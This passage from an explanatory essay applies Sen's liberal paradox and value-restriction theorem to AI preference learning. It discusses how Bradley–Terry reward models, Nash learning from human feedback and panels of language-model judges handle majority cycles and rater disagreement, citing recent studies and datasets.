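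But Sen thought it equally narrow to look only at process. If a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, the patient controls nothing, but whether the doctor follows the patient's known wishes still matters to the patient's liberty.

Describing rights as actions does not remove the conflict with unanimity either. In the book example, the result depends on who gets the first chance to read the only copy. If Prude goes first, he knows that Lewd will read the book if he declines. Prude prefers a to b, so he reads it himself, and there is no outcome that both would prefer. If Lewd goes first, he knows that Prude will leave the book unread if he declines. Lewd prefers b to c, so he reads it. Both would have preferred a, so this result violates the Pareto principle even though each acted freely and neither interfered with the other.

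### Waiving rights by contract

Prude and Lewd could avoid that result by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it. Gibbard's 1974 proposal builds on a similar idea. Karni (1976) explains in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that the proposal is a system of rights consistent with the Pareto principle and an unrestricted domain.

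Under this system, people give up a right when using it would leave them worse off once others' rights and unanimous preferences are applied. If Prude uses his right to put c above a, Lewd's right puts b above c, and Prude likes b less than a, so he waives his right. Lewd keeps his right to put b above c because unanimity puts a above b, and he likes a best. The social ranking is a, b, c, and Prude reads the book.

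One difficulty is enforcing the deal. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it and can pretend that he has. Making sure he reads it would require someone to supervise his private reading, which would be illiberal.

It is also unclear whether Prude and Lewd would want such a deal. Each may wish the other behaved differently without thinking it right to bargain over it. Gibbard's system also doesn't reconcile majority voting with rights. If a third voter shares Prude's ordering, a majority still prefers c to b and overrides Lewd's right, even though he has not waived it.

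### Weighing liberty against unanimity

Comparing people's well-being removes Arrow's impossibility, as the previous section described, but Sen argued in the Nobel lecture that it does not resolve the liberal paradox. Lewd has a claim to choose what he reads because it is his own life, whether or not he cares about the choice more than Prude does. The Pareto principle doesn't depend on comparisons either, because it applies whenever everyone prefers the same option, however strongly.

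Sen's solution was to let personal liberty and unanimous preference limit each other, so that neither should always prevail. To decide which should prevail in a given case, a society needs to know what its members think about the trade-off, as well as how they rank the options. For example, Prude might want Lewd not to read the book but also believe that people should choose their own reading. An ordinary ballot would record only Prude's preference about the book.

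Sen suggested that this may require society to choose in several stages, settling the priorities before applying them to particular decisions. A committee could similarly agree which matters belong to individual members before it collects any rankings. But if it settles that question by majority vote, the majority also decides how much protection the minority gets.

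## Applying the test to preferences that guide AI systems

Companies that train AI systems also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. To train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a second program, the reward model, to these comparisons. The reward model gives every answer a score, and they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

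In Sen's terms, the raters who compare answers are the voters, and the answers to one prompt are the options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that classical results are hard to apply if the options are whole AI models, which differ in a huge number of adjustable settings. Treating single answers as the options avoids this difficulty, but the test then covers only one prompt at a time.

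### One score for each answer

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

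Scores cannot form a cycle, because if x scores higher than y and y scores higher than z, then x scores higher than z. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses three raters with a majority cycle as an example of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. If raters with the orderings in Condorcet's pattern compare every pair, the model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, although each majority is two-thirds.

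Other formulas have the same limit. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no majority vote is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. Suitable scores therefore exist whenever an odd number of raters have strict, value-restricted orderings. The developer could assign descending scores to the answers, from the top of the majority ranking to the bottom.

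### The data that the test needs

To check a triple, the developer has to know how each rater orders all three answers. Single comparisons from different people do not provide this, however many there are. Consider two groups of five raters:

| | Orderings | Value-restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| First group | three raters hold x, y, z and two hold z, y, x | yes |
| Second group | one rater each holds x, y, z; x, z, y; y, x, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y | no |

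Both groups prefer x to y, y to z and x to z by 3 to 2 each time, but only the second group contains Condorcet's pattern, so identical pairwise counts can hide this difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when raters have different preferences, pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify how those preferences are distributed, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

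Pairwise counts are still useful for finding cycles. If enough people have compared each pair to establish the majorities, and those majorities form a cycle, the triple must fail the test.

Few public datasets contain what the test requires. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that typical RLHF datasets consist of pairwise comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that no two people rate the same item in the PRISM dataset, and that HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters. The Community Alignment dataset comes closer. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts in it. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes its raters as choosing one answer out of four.

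Raters' first choices are sometimes enough to show that a triple passes the test. If every rater of answers a, b, c and d chooses either a or b, then c is never best among a, b and c, so that triple passes. We still can't tell whether the triple a, c, d passes, because the raters who chose b haven't said how they rank the other three.

The most suitable data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on which a group might agree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes 2,710 sets of rankings, each from five people who ranked four statements. The paper uses the rankings to compare ways of fitting scores but does not report how many sets contain a cycle or pass Sen's test. These sets would be easy to count, and the pass rate on any one triple of statements could be compared with the 68.4% expected if five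 people ranked at random.

Even complete rankings are useful only if they record what people prefer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who answers at random can fill a cell in the test's table that would otherwise be empty, so a failed test may result from careless rating.

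### When a profile passes but the scores are wrong

Value restriction guarantees that suitable scores exist, but the usual method may not find them. Take the profile from the earlier Borda example, in which three voters rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, z, x. It passes the test, and the majority ranking is x, y, z. If five raters with these orderings compare every pair of answers, y wins 7 comparisons, x wins 6 and z wins 2. The Bradley–Terry model puts y first, with scores of about 1.55 for y, 1.24 for x and 0 for z:

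| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | 60% | 42% |
| x against z | 60% | 78% |
| y against z | 100% | 82% |

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by total wins. This is because, at the best-fitting scores, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals its actual number. If y scores higher than x, the model gives y a better chance than x against each of the other answers, and a better than even chance against x itself. So y has more predicted wins than x, and therefore more actual wins.

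An answer's total wins are its Borda score. Ge and colleagues credit the link between Borda and Bradley–Terry to a paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The link holds when the model can give each answer any score.

If raters do not compare all pairs equally often, the result can change. Suppose nobody compares y with z. Then x beats each of the others by 3 to 2, and the model now ranks x first, about 0.41 points above both, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the result can similarly depend on which comparisons are chosen when the majority preferences form a cycle.

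One remedy is to replace the individual comparisons for each pair with a single majority result. Answer x then has two wins, y has one and z has none, so the fitted order is x, y, z. The scores grow without limit unless constrained, but their order is correct. Nasipuri and colleagues attribute a method of this kind to Xiao and colleagues (2025).

The remedy requires several raters for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) cites another result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF agrees with the majority when only one person labels each comparison. But the "majority" in that case is one person's preference, which may differ from the group's. One rater picked at random from the five would prefer y to x 40% of the time.

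### Scores for answers that nobody has compared

A real reward model has to score new answers, so it calculates each score from features of the text. This creates a further problem, and Ge and colleagues studied a simple form of it. They described each answer by a list of numbers and made its score a weighted sum of those numbers. They also assumed that each rater's ordering comes from some weighted sum.

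Even then, Bradley–Terry can rank y above x when every rater prefers x to y. It can also fail to produce the majority ranking when that ranking exists and a weighted sum could express it. Ge and colleagues proved this for a broad class of fitting methods, and it holds even if raters compare all pairs equally often.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with three raters. Two share the same ordering, and the third reverses every pair in it except one. A profile with two orderings is always value-restricted, so the majority ranking is transitive. But the best-fitting scores reverse the one pair on which all three raters agree. The two answers in that pair have almost the same features, so the pair has little influence on the fit. The disputed pairs determine the weights, which happen to put those two answers in the wrong order.

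Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem persists with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. Each proof constructs a set of answers designed to make a formula of a given size fail, so the results do not show that a particular reward model fails on its own data. Choosing the comparisons more carefully helps in part. If the formula is a weighted sum and the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, it preserves unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, but it can still fail to reproduce the majority ranking.

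Ge and colleagues proposed a rule that respects both. It fills the ranking from the top, starting with the answers that win the most pairwise votes, and places an answer only if a weighted sum can rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

Nasipuri and colleagues developed a faster method and tested it on the Habermas Machine rankings. It first drops enough majority preferences to break any cycles, then looks for weights that violate few of the rest. The table shows the share of preferences that each method reversed for 500 questions:

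| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Held by a majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

These figures measure agreement with the rankings used to fit the weights, not with new rankings. The weighted sums had 768 features for 2,000 statements, which gave them a lot of flexibility to fit the data. With 150 features, the totals were 25.7% for Bradley–Terry and 23.5% for the new method, and Bradley–Terry reversed slightly fewer unanimous preferences.

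### How likely a cycle is among raters

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost certain when there are many answers. If at least three raters independently rank n answers at random, the probability of a majority cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. This effect comes from having more answers, although Dong and colleagues attribute it to having more raters.

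The result also holds in the Luce model, where some orderings can be more likely than others. In this model, each answer has a weight. A rater picks a first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each next answer the same way from those left. The weights may differ as long as they stay between two fixed limits.

The Luce model gives less reason for pessimism than it may seem to. The chance that a rater puts x above y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. For a fixed list of answers with different weights, majority voting by a large enough group of raters will therefore almost certainly rank the answers by weight, without a cycle. Cycles appear in the theorem because the number of raters stays fixed while the list grows, adding triples in which a cycle can arise by chance.

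A developer who compares three or four answers per prompt is in a different position. Liu and colleagues found that, with three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six orderings produce a cycle, close to the 6.25% in the similar model described earlier.

There is little evidence from real feedback. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined some of these models and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others, which made it the Condorcet winner. Stricter forms of consistency failed in the same data. The votes come from many people and prompts, so they can't be used to tell whether value restriction holds. A Condorcet winner can also exist even if the models below it form a cycle.

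### Training without scores

If there is a cycle, a developer can drop the scores and train on the pairwise preferences directly. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, a program estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. The developer then trains two language models against each other, each to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could make its answers preferred more often by changing them.

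Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't one, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers. This equilibrium is the maximal lottery described earlier among the fallback rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) discuss the connection in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The method would always give x for the five raters above, in agreement with the majority, and would give each answer a third of the time for Condorcet's pattern. The proof leaves out a penalty that developers normally add to keep the trained model close to the original.

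*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends such lotteries for training in general. Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it preserves them only when there is no Condorcet winner. The two raters who prefer y get nothing from it. Giving different answers to the same question may also be undesirable if the question has policy consequences or people expect a consistent reply.

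*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses an intermediate approach, using a preference model that can represent cycles explicitly. Such a model predicts cyclic preferences more accurately, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing an answer.

### Two impossibility theorems applied to AI

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and Sen's 1970 theorem to RLHF. Mishra concluded that no voting rule can democratically align an AI system with everyone, and that any system trained on group feedback will violate some users' private preferences.

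Both theorems assume that raters may hold any orderings. Against the argument from Arrow, restricting the domain is a good reply, because majority voting avoids cycles when an odd number of raters have value-restricted orderings. Mishra's own illustration does not meet this condition:

| Share of raters | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 45% | 2, 3, 1 |
| 25% | 3, 1, 2 |

This is Condorcet's pattern, and the majorities form a cycle. Mishra uses it to show that voting rules can disagree but mistakenly swaps the winners. Plurality voting elects option 2, while option 1 wins if the supporters of option 3 transfer their votes. The example shows what can go wrong when the test fails, but it doesn't show that the test usually fails.

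Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw a more constructive lesson in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They point to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions, which includes Sen's 1966 theorem, and to methods that combine approvals, grades or judgements instead of rankings.

Restricting the domain in this way does not answer the argument from Sen's 1970 theorem, because value restriction doesn't protect rights. But Mishra's example of that theorem does not work. Two raters, A and B, consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and is decisive over 1 and 3. B ranks them 2, 3, 1 and is decisive over 2 and 3.

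The social ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both rights. It also respects the only unanimous preference, which is for 3 over 1, so there is no conflict. A conflict would require B to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. B would then most want the system to call the party fascist, but in Mishra's story B rejects that claim.

The example is also weak because what a shared system says about a party is not one rater's private matter, unlike the colour of Ann's walls. Some choices about an AI system are more private, such as whether it addresses a user formally. A developer can let each user decide these and collect rankings only for behaviour that all users share. Mishra's recommendation to build separate systems for groups with particular values partly does this. Members of such a group may also be more likely to have value-restricted preferences, but the developer would have to test that for each group.

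### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models in place of human raters because the models are cheaper and faster. The 1966 theorem can apply to a panel of these models only if each one has an ordering of the options. Researchers have measured inconsistency directly in language models, though people can be inconsistent too.

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three models judged long answers to questions. The rate of cycles within a single judge's choices was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in 5% to 9% of evaluations. The models in the first study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have different rates.

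A violation of transitivity is more serious the further the judge is from consistency. Suppose a judge always prefers x to y and y to z. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that a simple count of violations treats the judge as equally intransitive whether it prefers x to z 49% of the time or never. The paper therefore also measures the size of the deviation.

A judge whose preferences form a cycle has no ordering to enter in the test's table. Majority voting produces a cycle even when that judge is the only one on the panel. Whether a developer can fix the inconsistency depends on its cause.

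*Voting with the Graph* attributes most cycles to random error. If so, asking the same question many times and taking the most common reply should reveal an ordering. The paper's method instead looks for the largest set of judgements that contains no cycle and discards the rest as noise.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation. It found cycles across models and subjects that no single ordering could explain but a mixture of several consistent orderings could. If that is the cause, repeating the questions would not remove the cycles. A model that uses each of the three orderings in Condorcet's pattern a third of the time will prefer x to y in about two-thirds of its replies to that comparison, and likewise y to z and z to x.

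A developer can ask the judge to rank all the answers at once, which forces each reply to be an ordering. If the ranking changes from one run to the next, the developer can treat the runs as separate voters and test them for value restriction. For judges that compare pairs, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for whether an ordering fits a model's choices. The weaker standard requires the choices to agree with the ordering at least half the time on every pair, and the stricter one raises this to at least 90% of the time.

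### Panels of judges

Cycles are common when many systems are compared. *Close and Sort* (2026) divided AI systems into groups of seven by ability and used ten model judges and 40 blocks of questions to construct 400 preference profiles for each group. In the strongest group, 29.5% of the profiles were cyclic, compared with 40.25% in the sixth. Seven systems form 35 triples, any of which could contain a cycle.

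The voters can be written principles instead of judges. Some developers use principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to guide comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Three principles are enough to produce a cycle if their rankings of three answers form Condorcet's pattern.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures, such as accuracy and speed, as voters who rank AI models. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in a well-known benchmark. The search covered every set of three measures from a group of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a particular set does.

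Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a panel's majority vote less reliable. Condorcet also showed that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but with independent errors they would almost never have been wrong.

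Sen's theorem does not assume that voters judge independently. It requires an odd number of concerned voters, and nine judges who make the same errors still count as nine. Similar judges are more likely to pass the test, because they hold fewer different orderings. If they pass, the majority ranking is transitive, but that is not evidence that it is correct. In the extreme case, if three judges on a panel of five are copies of one model, they decide every vote.

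### AI systems that vote on people's behalf

Some systems predict how people would vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the Habermas Machine uses a personalised reward model to predict how each member would rank the draft statements. The machine then combines the predicted rankings, for example with the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. In *Habermolt* (2026), each user has an AI agent that ranks the statements for them and can also propose new ones. The Schulze method again determines the winner.

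Both systems produce complete rankings of the same options, so anyone with access to them can run Sen's test without further data. But the test then checks predicted rankings, which may differ from the ones people would give. If the reward model or the agents fail to predict an unusual view, the predictions may lack the one ordering that would complete Condorcet's pattern, and a group that has a cycle will appear to pass. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking the members of a sample of groups to rank the statements.
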